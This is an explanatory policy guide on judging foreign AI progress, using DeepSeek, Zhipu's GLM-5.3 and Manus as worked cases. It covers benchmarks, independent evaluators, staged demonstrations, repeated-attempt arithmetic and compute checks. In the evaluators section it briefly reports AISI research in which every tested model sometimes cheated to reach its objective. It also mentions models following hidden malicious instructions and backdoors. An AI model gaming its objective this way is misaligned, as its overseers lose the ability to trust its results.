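# How policy-makers can evaluate foreign AI progress: independent review, capability tests and records of use

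## What a claim about foreign AI progress says, and who checks it

Evaluating foreign AI progress means judging how capable another country's artificial intelligence systems are, how their makers built them and who uses them. Governments do it to decide what to ban, what to defend against and where to spend research money. Their sources are rarely neutral. Most of the information comes from the company that built the system, media tied to that company's government, or competitors and politicians abroad who have their own reasons to exaggerate or understate what the system can do. The best-documented cases are Western assessments of Chinese models, though officials in Beijing or Delhi face the same problem when they assess American ones.

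The systems are mostly large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and computer code and can then write, answer questions and carry out tasks. The frontier is the set of most capable models at a given date, counting only models the public can use unless stated otherwise. A closed model runs only on its developer's service, where users send requests and get answers back. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produced, so anyone can download, run and modify it. The leading American models are mostly closed and the leading Chinese ones mostly open-weight. Outsiders can therefore run many Chinese models on their own machines and examine them without permission for as long as their budget allows. Evaluators usually compare models with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.

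### Five claims that people run together

In August 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu released the model GLM-5.3 and said it found software bugs about as well as the leading American models. It reportedly scored higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a benchmark of real-world cybersecurity problems, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026).

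Zhipu also reported running the model on 269 real software projects and finding 2,436 vulnerabilities, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity and some about forty years old. The claim that a model can do a job is bigger and harder to check, because a reader needs to know how many of the flaws were real and new, and how much of the work people did. It matters for cyber defence because people who defend a network care much less about a model's rank than about whether an attacker could use it to build a working exploit, meaning code that turns a flaw into a break-in. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, based its warning about GLM-5.3 partly on a finding that the model could build complete exploits by itself. That finding came from an American developer that competes with Zhipu.

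Other claims concern a model's origin, namely that the developer built it cheaply or without outside help. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities. It also concluded that Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to do this. The state broadcaster CGTN (2025) had earlier dismissed the American debate about Chinese AI as political labelling and called for "objective experiments and verifiable data". Benchmark scores cannot settle this dispute, because a copy may perform as well as an original.

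The case for export controls depends heavily on how a foreign laboratory achieved its results. The U.S. federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) treats denying adversaries access to advanced AI computing power as a matter of national security. If a Chinese laboratory can get close to the frontier with few chips, the controls are less effective than their supporters hoped. If it used smuggled chips or outputs copied from American models, the same test score is a reason for stricter enforcement, or for closer checks on who opens accounts with American developers.

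A claim can also be about uptake, the use of a system by people, firms or governments. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, and that much of this use was hard to trace because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. This matters most for procurement bans. The committee cites Huawei as a precedent. Small American carriers kept buying its network equipment after a 2012 warning from Congress, and Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. For AI, The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* describes limits on the use of models from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, and an order for the Pentagon's chief digital officer to build a department-wide framework for assessing and buying AI. A ban also needs evidence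 about security, such as whether a model will follow malicious instructions hidden in its input, which a high score or a large user base does not provide.

The broadest claim is that a whole country is catching up. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, October 2026) put the performance gap between the top Chinese models and their American rivals at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. That figure means little until the reader knows which tests went into it, because a 3 percent gap can hide a large difference in ability on tests where every good model already scores near the maximum. Such claims drive research funding. The House report's first group of recommendations, headed "Build the American Alternative", responds to its finding that the United States has no competitive open-weight model at the price and performance the market wants.

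The gap may also be the wrong thing to measure. CNAS (2026), a Washington security think tank, argues for assessing risk in absolute terms, by what Chinese systems can do and not only by how far behind they are. It makes no difference to a hospital under attack that the attacker's model is half a year out of date, though the lag may matter a good deal to a ministry dividing up a research budget.

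An evaluation can keep these claims separate. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published by the US standards agency NIST in September 2025, reported performance, cost, security and adoption under separate headings. It found that DeepSeek's models trailed on performance while their use rose fast. In the same press release, the Commerce Secretary reduced these findings to "American AI dominates".

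### Three rules, and the reasons for them

Advisers commonly give officials three rules for handling claims about foreign AI progress: wait for independent evaluation, look for consistent results across tests, and track whether anyone uses the system.

An independent evaluation is a test designed and run by someone other than the developer, with no stake in the result. A developer chooses the benchmark, the settings and the results that go into its announcement, so it can mislead readers a great deal without publishing a false number. In an independent evaluation, the outside tester makes those choices. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes independent evaluation as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities, and considers the science too young for it to certify with confidence that a system is safe. Independent results can arrive fairly quickly.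 *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) notes that CAISI, the US government's testing body, published its own assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities on 17 September 2026. That was a month after the press reported Zhipu's claim.

Consistency across tests matters because a single result can mislead. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out that performance varies substantially with the prompts, the tools, the time allowed and the skill of the user. Evaluators call managing these factors elicitation. A high score may reflect a favourable set-up or contamination, which is the presence of test tasks or close copies of them in the training data. Strong results on many unrelated tests, some of them secret, are much harder to explain in these ways. SC Media noted that GLM-5.3 did worse than Western models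 on other security and coding benchmarks. Zhipu's claim about finding bugs could still be true, since a model can be very good at one thing, but the weaker scores rule out reading the CyberGym result as general parity.

Uptake is worth tracking because people who rely on a system for daily work run into faults that no benchmark covers, and some of them stop using it. In its AI plan, the U.S. federal government argued that slow adoption, more than any shortage of models, was holding back the benefits of AI. It told the Defense Department to keep comparing how far American and rival national security establishments have adopted AI tools. But use depends on price and convenience as well as quality. Many businesses hold data they cannot send to a closed model's vendor, so they may choose an open-weight model even if it is somewhat worse. Uptake is therefore good evidence that people depend on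 a system, but weaker evidence of how capable it is.

### Matching the claim to the test

None of the rules helps much unless someone has identified exactly what is being claimed. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues), a September 2025 policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI), gives officials three questions to ask: what exactly is the claim, what did the test measure, and do the two match?

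Answering them starts with a distinction between a criterion, which a tester can measure directly, and a construct, which is abstract and which nobody can measure directly. Accuracy at arithmetic is a criterion, and intelligence is a construct. High marks on a standardised mathematics test go some way towards showing that a model will serve as a calculator. High marks on Olympiad problems do much less to show that it is intelligent. To decide whether evidence and claim match, the brief goes through five kinds of validity:

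- Content validity: the test covers all the relevant cases.
- Criterion validity: its results agree with an established standard that others have already validated.
- Construct validity: it measures the intended ability, and not something else such as language skill or a knack for taking tests.
- External validity: the results carry over to other settings, including real ones.
- Consequential validity: the evaluation takes account of what happens when people interpret and act on the scores.

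The brief's worked example is GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with doctorates get only 65 percent right. Some developers have cited high scores as proof of graduate-level "scientific reasoning", and Salaudeen and colleagues sort what people infer from those scores into three claims, from narrowest to broadest.

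The narrowest claim based on a GPQA score is that a model can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. GPQA mostly supports this claim, because experts wrote and selected the questions and results on them carry over to other graduate-level assessments. A broader claim is that the model can answer graduate-level questions across specialised scientific fields. GPQA doesn't provide enough evidence for this, since it leaves out medicine and engineering, and its multiple-choice format may miss deeper analysis. Adding more fields and open-ended questions would strengthen the evidence.

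The broadest claim is that the model has general reasoning ability, which according to the brief is largely unsupported. To support it, a developer would have to show that the questions cover different types of reasoning, that scores correlate with those on other established reasoning tests, and that the ability extends beyond science, such as to logic puzzles or philosophical argument. The developer could begin by comparing GPQA scores with results on real graduate examinations.

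The paper describes its scoring as subjective, and another panel might well score differently. More importantly, an unsupported claim may still be true. A model with a high GPQA score may reason very well, even though the score isn't enough to establish that. An official who takes "not validated" to mean "not capable" makes the opposite mistake to accepting an unsupported claim, and in cyber defence it could be the more harmful of the two.

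Zhipu's announcement follows the same pattern. The company claimed that its model finds bugs as well as the best American models do, and its evidence was one benchmark, CyberGym, and its own count of flaws in real software. The benchmark result supports only a claim about performance on CyberGym. The count bears on practical usefulness, but a comparison with American models would require running them on the same 269 projects. Policy-makers can also ask the three questions about claims of origin, cost and uptake, though the evidence for those comes mostly from records and very little from testing.

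### The evaluators

A few organisations do most of the outside checking, and they differ in who funds them and what they can access.

CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US Commerce Department. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. In July 2025, the Action Plan recommended that it assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems, the state of international competition, and security weaknesses, including backdoors (hidden ways to make a model misbehave). The plan also called for it to study how far Chinese frontier models follow Communist Party talking points and censorship, and to publish the results "as appropriate". CAISI can download open-weight Chinese models, but it relies on developers' voluntary cooperation to evaluate closed American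 ones. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) mentions voluntary agreements, and Johnson, a reporter for the news site CyberScoop, describes informal work with OpenAI and Anthropic.

CAISI has no tie to the Chinese developers it tests, but it has a stake in the results, since its duties under the same U.S. Department of Commerce statement include helping to ensure American dominance of international AI standards. It also became less independent of the White House during 2026. In June, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials about reports that the government had ordered CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. His letter also describes an executive order of 2 June that set up a classified process for benchmarking the cyber abilities of advanced models, in which the director of the National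 Security Agency decides when to share results with developers and researchers. Classified results may be useful to the government that holds them, but nobody outside it can check them.

Despite the halt, assessments of two Chinese models came out in July and September. By October the body had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited a report in The Information. In November *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Some critics quoted in the story fear that officials could alter or mute the center's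 findings to please the technology industry. Others expect that being closer to the president will make the center more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

That counterpart is UK AISI, which the British government funds and which also relies on developers' cooperation to test closed models. It worked with CAISI on the July assessment of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) credits the institute with world-leading technical credibility. Chatham House is a London think tank urging Britain to make more use of the institute, so it has some reason to rate it highly. But it supports its praise with a good example, AISI research in which every model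 tested sometimes cheated to reach its objective, wherever its developer was based.

Epoch AI is a non-profit research group funded mainly by philanthropic grants, and it has also done commissioned work for developers, including OpenAI. It combines many benchmarks into a single scale to estimate capability lag, the time between a leading model's release and the release of a rival's model that performs as well. Barry applied this method to GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Such estimates quickly enter political debate. For example, Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, cited one from Epoch in testimony to Congress in April 2026. Artificial Analysis is a private firm that publishes free rankings of models and makes money by selling data and services to companies. Both groups mostly test models that any paying customer can use and models with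 public weights.

China's most regular official evaluator is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. It has run a safety benchmark since April 2024 and reports every quarter, but it does not attribute scores to particular companies, according to *Abandoned?*, an issue of political scientist Jeff Ding's newsletter ChinAI. Foreign governments can therefore learn how Chinese models perform as a group, but not how any one model performs. The scope has also shrunk, and the update for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up.

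SuperCLUE, a benchmarking platform that grew out of a community of Chinese language-technology researchers, ranks models by name and updates some of its tests weekly. Its funding is less transparent than that of the government bodies. When ChinAI checked in 2025, SuperCLUE's original safety benchmark had not been updated for about a year and a half, though the group had since built a separate security test with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. In *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, Chen (2026) reported a new state-led effort to test for problems such as data leaks and hallucination. Chinese evaluators usually have more difficulty getting access to American models than American evaluators have with Chinese ones, because OpenAI and Anthropic publish no weights for their best models and do not offer their services in mainland China.

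## Developers' announcements and demonstrations

Officials usually first hear of a foreign system from its developer, in a launch post with a table of scores and a video of the system at work. An honest video proves that the system did the task at least once, under conditions the developer chose. Viewers can't tell from it how many attempts the developer made, whether a person helped, or which other tasks the developer tried and dropped.

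These omissions matter most for AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in many steps, such as browsing websites, writing code and opening files. An agent may finish a task on one run and get stuck on the same task on the next.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If an agent succeeds at a task 20 percent of the time and its attempts are independent, a developer who films ten attempts has about an 89 percent chance of getting at least one success to publish (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A much better agent, which succeeds 80 percent of the time, has only about a 33 percent chance of completing the task five times in a row in front of an audience (0.8⁵).

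Evaluators have a measure for each situation. Success in at least one of k tries, usually written pass@k, equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance of success in a single try. *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025), a technical report on an AI agent, uses this measure under the name Pass@N. Success in all k tries, often written pass^k, equals p^k. The two are the same for a single try and move apart quickly after that:

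| Success rate in one try | At least one of ten | All five of five | All ten of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 0.03% | almost never |
| 50% | 99.9% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 80% | over 99.9% | 33% | 11% |
| 95% | over 99.9% | 77% | 60% |

The right measure depends on the job. An attacker trying to break into a network can often fail hundreds of times and needs only one success, so pass@k is the better measure of the danger. An office that wants an agent to pay its invoices needs every payment to be right. Demonstrations tend to show that a system can succeed once, even when the product is meant for office work that requires it to succeed every time.

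Showing several tasks in a demonstration adds less evidence of reliability than one might expect. If an agent succeeds 20 percent of the time at each of three tasks, a developer who privately makes ten attempts at each has a 71 percent chance of recording at least one success on all three, which is enough for a flawless video.

The formulas assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, but the chance varies between real tasks. An agent may average 20 percent because it always solves one task in five and never solves the rest, in which case retrying does not help. A developer who knows which tasks the agent can solve can demonstrate those live to journalists and succeed every time. Asking to see the same task again would not expose this, but asking for a different one might.

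### Manus

In March 2025 the Chinese startup Butterfly Effect, until then known for its browser extension, Monica, released a video of an agent, Manus. Its chief scientist, Yichao Ji, called Manus "completely autonomous" and "potentially a glimpse into AGI", according to Axios' *New Chinese AI agent draws DeepSeek comparison*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) loosely means a system that can match people at most intellectual work. *New Chinese AI Agent Manus Is Said to Beat OpenAI's Deep Research* (Liu, 2025) describes the three tasks in the video. Manus opened a compressed file of ten résumés and ranked the candidates in a spreadsheet, listed New York properties in safe areas with good schools, and compared three stocks. DeepSeek had recently alarmed Silicon Valley by claiming to have trained a competitive model very cheaply, and some American observers took Manus as another sign that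 China was catching up.

The company also claimed record scores on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, wrote 466 questions that are conceptually simple for people but require skills such as web browsing and reasoning. People got 92 percent right, and OpenAI's GPT-4 with plugins got 15 percent. The researchers published the questions but kept back the answers to 300 of them. Manus listed these scores on its launch page, all for a single try per question in its own case and OpenAI's:

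| GAIA level | Manus | OpenAI Deep Research | Previous best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 86.5% | 74.3% | 67.9% |
| 2 | 70.1% | 69.1% | 67.4% |
| 3 (hardest) | 57.7% | 47.6% | 42.3% |

According to the notes under the chart, the company tested Manus in the configuration its users got, which is good practice, and copied the Deep Research figures from OpenAI's release post. Each company had therefore tested its own product. Some press coverage left this out. eWeek's *Is the New Manus AI Agent Better Than OpenAI’s?* said that the Manus team had measured its agent "directly against OpenAI". Liu called GAIA "a third-party evaluation system". A third party did write the questions, but the phrase could easily suggest that a third party had also run the test. Articles that repeat these scores give officials no additional independent evidence.

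Manus did not state on the page which questions it used. If it used the 165 with public answers, its lead comes to less than one question out of 86 on Level 2 and two or three out of 26 on Level 3.

A Princeton University team later ran GAIA independently. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) covers 23 runs of 14 models in two scaffolds, which are software that gives a model tools and manages its steps. Manus is not among them, but the results are relevant to its claim. On the team's *GAIA Benchmark* page, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at the same reasoning setting, answered 64 percent of the public questions correctly in one scaffold and 36 percent in the other. A small company could therefore plausibly have gained a lot by building good software around someone else's model. But none of the 23 runs passed 65 percent, even with models newer than Manus, while Manus' figures would average about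 73 percent on those questions. The claim may be true, but the Princeton runs don't directly support it.

Few people could test Manus themselves, since under 1 percent of the waiting list had received an invitation code when the reporter for MIT Technology Review's *Everyone in AI is talking about Manus* tried the agent. Sellers listed codes at 50,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $7,000 to $14,000), according to ChinaTalk's *Manus*, which doubted that anyone had paid. In AIwire's *China's Manus AI* (2025), product partner Zhang Tao blamed limited server capacity, and KrASIA reported that he said publicly that the company had never had a marketing budget. Users' reports of slow responses and crashes fit the server capacity explanation. Still, the company chose who got access, and according to ChinaTalk it gave early access to selected YouTubers and Twitter influencers, so the early testers were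 not a random sample.

Testers' verdicts on Manus varied widely. Derya Unutmaz, an immunology professor, gave the same task to Manus and OpenAI's agent. Quartz reported that OpenAI's finished in under 15 minutes and Manus failed after 50. Yet Fortune (2025) quoted him praising Manus for "great quality outcomes", if slow ones. A software developer in Bangalore built a website and a game with Manus and had never seen anything like it. Yiran Chen, an engineering professor at Duke University, called it "a half-finished product". MIT Technology Review's reporter compared it to a bright intern who sometimes cut corners but improved with feedback. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Why Manus Matters* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball tentatively judged it, after a couple of prompts, the best general computer-using agent he had tried, though glitchy. Such mixed results are what one would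 expect from an agent that works some of the time, but none of these testers reported enough runs to estimate how often.

ChinaTalk reported that when users asked Manus for its own system files, the output indicated that it ran on Anthropic's Claude models. Co-founder Ji publicly confirmed this and said Manus also used versions of Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model family, that his team had trained further. The company published no detailed paper, code or weights.

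Manus was therefore poor evidence of how well Chinese laboratories could train models, because much of its ability came from an American model. It was better evidence that a small Chinese team could use other developers' models to build an agent that some experienced testers preferred to the American products. Experts disagreed about how significant this was. Alexander Doria, co-founder of a French AI laboratory, saw little in Manus beyond what Claude could already do, whereas Ball told Quartz that it was "actually advancing the frontier". The case is awkward for chip controls, because a company that rents its main model from abroad needs far fewer advanced chips of its own.

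The American venture firm Benchmark invested $75 million in Manus in April 2025, and the company moved its headquarters to Singapore, according to Deutscher (2026), in *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation*. In December, Manus announced that it had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue, Fortune (2025) reported, and Meta agreed to buy it, reportedly for more than $2 billion. Beijing then opened an investigation and by April 2026 had banned foreign investment in Manus, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *'Independent company': Manus leaves Meta after China block*. Manus' *A Note to Our Users* (2026) explains that the company had to delete data that some users had created since 29 December in order to separate from Meta. Manus announced on 1 September that it was independent again.

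In October Manus raised over $500 million. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) cites a June press report that its revenue was running at about $500 million a year. The revenue figures come from the company and unnamed sources, so they deserve some caution, but investors were willing to back them with a lot of money. The people who dismissed Manus in 2025 as a shell around Claude had a point about where its abilities came from, but they could infer very little from that about whether customers would pay for it.

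### Edited and recorded demonstrations

Manus published step-by-step replays of its agent's work, which let viewers inspect the runs it had chosen to show. Some developers have given viewers less to inspect. The models from two 2023 launches are now outdated, but the problems those launches illustrate persist.

On 6 December 2023 Google introduced its Gemini models with a video in which Gemini appeared to watch a person's hands and chat about what it saw. Google told the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson that it had used still frames from the footage and typed prompts. It had disclosed in the video's description that it had cut the delays and shortened the answers. In the video, a hand silently makes three gestures and Gemini recognises rock, paper, scissors. According to Google's post about how it made the video, the company gave the model images of all three gestures at once, asked what the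 person was doing and added the hint that it was a game. The model did recognise the game, but it had not shown that it could follow live video and speech, which was the impressive part.

Baidu's founder Robin Li presented ERNIE Bot, an early Chinese rival to ChatGPT, on 16 March 2023 using recorded answers. Investors took the recording as a sign of weakness, and Baidu's shares in Hong Kong fell by as much as 10 percent during the event. They recovered the next day, after brokerages with early access reported on their own tests of the chatbot. The investors had read too much into the recording. A live demonstration can fail through bad luck, as the table above shows, so a cautious company may well use a recording even if its system is good.

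### What other speakers stand to gain

Officials also hear about foreign systems from people who had no part in building them. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, from the AI policy publication Transformer, collects many of their statements. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded two research groups that helped shape American thinking on chip controls.

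American laboratories can gain money and favourable rules when a Chinese rival appears strong. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In its March 2025 comments on the government's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in every proposal, including one to relax copyright limits on training data. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a 2024 essay for restricting rivals' access to key chips. Such limits would also hold back Anthropic's competitors, though Amodei may sincerely believe that they make the world safer.

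Defence contractors and investors have similar reasons to warn about foreign AI progress. On 21 January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win "the AI War". Scale had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. In 2024 the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website opposing a Californian safety bill, warning that the bill would let China take the lead. That year the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy to beat China, and soon afterwards he started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres.

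Nvidia wants to sell chips in China, so its interest in export controls is the opposite of Anthropic's. It called the controls "misguided" in January 2025. That November its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Financial Times that China was going to win the AI race, but softened the remark within hours. If China is about to catch up anyway, the controls achieve little and cost Nvidia sales. Other suppliers have similar but smaller commercial interests. When Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2025), announced Manus as a customer, it called Manus "the world’s first general purpose AI agent", although OpenAI and Anthropic had released general computer-using agents earlier.

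Government officials may describe the same foreign company as strong or weak, depending on the policy they are defending. In January 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, cited DeepSeek's R1 model as proof that the AI race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to revoke his predecessor's AI order. Eight months later the Commerce Secretary said the government's tests of DeepSeek's models showed American dominance and, like Sacks, credited the president's policies.

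Chinese state media have an interest in showing that American controls have failed and that national champions are rising. The state-owned China Daily covered the Manus launch on 6 March 2025 under a headline about it "challenging GPT and DeepSeek", a few days before Ji publicly confirmed that it ran partly on an American model. Others in China prefer a lower profile. Butterfly Effect wanted customers abroad, and ChinaTalk found no mention on the Monica website that the company was based in China. Beijing's economic planners have compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, and Transformer notes that the national AI+ plan doesn't mention AGI. Transformer takes this as a fair account of China's priorities. It could also be meant partly to reassure foreign governments, and the wording alone isn't enough to tell.

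Knowing that a speaker has an interest in a system's success helps an analyst decide which statements need more checking, though the interest doesn't make those statements false. Admissions against that interest deserve extra weight. Zhang Tao's remark in March 2025 that Manus was "still in its infancy" was therefore one of the more useful statements anyone at the company made about it.

### Questions for a demonstration, and reasons to watch it

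An analyst who sees a striking demonstration should ask the developer, or find out some other way:

- How many times did the team run this task, and what happened in the other runs?
- Who chose the task, and which ones did they drop?
- What did people do between the instruction and the result? Rewriting prompts, choosing among several answers and cutting out waiting time all count.
- Whose models does the system run on?
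- Who outside the company has used it, and who picked them?
- Can anyone check the result? GAIA questions have one right answer each, but a ranking of ten résumés has no answer key.

In October 2026, Deutscher reported a promise that Manus 2.0 would cut token use, roughly the amount of text the model processes, by 23.2 percent "across some tasks". Such a precise figure is of little use unless readers know which tasks it covers.

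The best check is to bring a task that the developer has not seen and watch several runs from start to finish. Even then, a few successes are weak evidence of reliability. Five successes in five runs rule out only success rates below about 55 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Showing with the same confidence that an agent succeeds at least 90 percent of the time takes 29 successes in a row.

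It would still be a mistake to ignore demonstrations until better evidence arrives. They often come weeks or months before an outside test, and a single genuine success shows that the task is possible. That may be enough for network defenders to start preparing, because attackers can retry. Reliability can also improve fast. GPT-4 with plugins answered 15 percent of GAIA's questions in 2023, and by 2025 the best agent in the Princeton runs answered 65 percent of the public ones. Chen's description of Manus as half-finished was fair in March 2025, but by December the company had reported its $100 million in recurring revenue.

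A ministry can act on the warning inexpensively by getting an account, having its own staff try twenty tasks from their daily work, and recording every failure. If the results are good, it can ask a testing body to look further. It should wait for stronger evidence before deciding on bans or budgets.

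## Technical papers, published weights and replication

A developer that publishes a technical report and its model's weights gives outsiders far more to check than a launch video does. A full independent review has five steps:

| Step | What the reviewer needs | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Read the technical report | The report | What the developer actually claims, and which weaknesses it admits |
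| Check that the numbers fit together | The report and a calculator | Whether the claims are consistent and physically possible |
| Download and inspect the weights | The weights and a large server | The model's size and design, and how it performs |
| Repeat the method on a smaller scale | A description of the method, a base model and at least one rented chip | Whether the method works for other people |
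| Look for signs of where the ability came from | The training data, or the records of the company whose model was supposedly copied | Whether the developer relied on someone else's model |

The first two steps may take an afternoon, but the last may be impossible without records that only the developer or its accuser holds. DeepSeek is a useful example because it published an unusual amount about its V3 and R1 models, and because investors and officials drew large conclusions from a single number.

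### Checking DeepSeek's cost claim

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training took 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU hour. In January 2025, investors dumped technology shares over DeepSeek's claims of low cost. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said in 2023 that training his company's foundation models cost "much more" than $100 million, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*.

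An outsider can test DeepSeek's figure with the rule of thumb that training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Parameters are the numbers that make up the weights, and a token is a word or a piece of one. About two of the six operations go into predicting the next token, and the other four into working out how to adjust the parameters. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so the calculation should use 37 billion. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens.

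- Total computation: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations
- Chip time: 2.788 million hours × 3,600 ≈ 1.0 × 10¹⁰ seconds
- Speed per chip: about 330 trillion operations per second

Nvidia rates the H800 at roughly 990 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with the less precise 8-bit numbers, which DeepSeek used for much of the work. The implied speed is a third of the 16-bit limit and a sixth of the 8-bit limit, which is plausible for a large, well-run cluster. If DeepSeek had claimed 400,000 chip-hours, each chip would have had to run faster than its rated maximum.

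The smaller figures are also consistent. DeepSeek gives 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, or 2.664 million hours for the main run. On the company's 2,048 chips, that would take about 54 days, which fits its report of "less than two months". Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 hours and the final tuning took 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million.

The claim is therefore coherent but unproven, because DeepSeek supplied both the token count and the chip-hours, and outsiders can't check either. A company that understated both by half would pass the same check. Understating only the hours by half would imply about 650 trillion operations per second, which is suspiciously fast but still below the chip's 8-bit limit.

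The figure also excludes salaries and, DeepSeek says in the report, earlier research and trial experiments on the model's design and data. The $2 is an assumed rent, although DeepSeek trained the model on its own cluster. If chips cost $30,000 each, 2,048 of them would cost about $60 million, excluding networking and a building. Rent is a fair measure of the cost of one run, since the chips can be used again. But a newcomer would have to obtain the chips and also pay for failed experiments.

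Outside commentary has mostly added other costs to DeepSeek's published figure without revisiting the original calculation. *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a Nature news story reprinted in Scientific American, puts the base model at about $6 million, adds $294,000 for turning it into R1, and compares this with the tens of millions of dollars that rival models reportedly cost. In a joint advisory on Chinese distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) call the $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data that DeepSeek allegedly extracted from American models.

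The figure is therefore good evidence that DeepSeek trained V3 efficiently, but it is a poor guide to the cost of running a laboratory that can produce such a model. Officials need to know that cost to judge whether chip controls work, and it depends on how many chips DeepSeek has in total and how much of that stock it used for experiments.

### What the weights can show

Anyone can download the weights of V3 and R1. At one byte per parameter, each model takes up about 670 gigabytes, slightly more than a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips can hold, so a reviewer needs a bigger machine or several connected ones. The reviewer can then count the parameters, confirm the design and run any tests they find useful. Anyone can therefore verify one of DeepSeek's claims used in the compute check, the figure of 37 billion active parameters.

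A reviewer can also compare the weights with those of other open-weight models. If a company lightly retrains somebody else's model and presents it as its own, most of the weights will usually be close to the original's. DeepSeek published six smaller models built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, and disclosed this in their names.

This method doesn't work for distillation from a closed model. Distillation copies a model's answers without copying its weights, and the reviewer can't access the closed model's weights to make a comparison. The published weights also contain no record of what the training cost or how long it took.

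A model's behaviour is only weak evidence of how it was trained. A model that introduces itself as ChatGPT has probably trained on text that ChatGPT wrote, but its developer may have collected that text by accident. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that some of the web pages it collected for V3 contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. It says it used only ordinary web pages and e-books for this stage of training and did not add such answers on purpose.

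### The peer review of R1

R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. DeepSeek released it with a paper in January 2025, and Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the paper that September. Scientific American described R1 as apparently the first major language model to go through peer review.

The paper's main claim is that a model can learn to reason by trial and error, without people showing it how. DeepSeek started from the V3 base model and gave it questions with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics, programming and science. For each question the model produced 16 attempts. A program marked every attempt and gave it a reward *r*, and the training method then scored each attempt against the rest of its group:

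advantage = (*r* − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to produce text like the right attempts and less likely to produce text like the wrong ones. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the question contributes nothing to training, so the questions can't be too easy or too hard.

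DeepSeek called the first result R1-Zero. Over 10,400 training steps, its score on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The company then added example-based training and further rounds of trial and error to make the final R1, partly because R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English.

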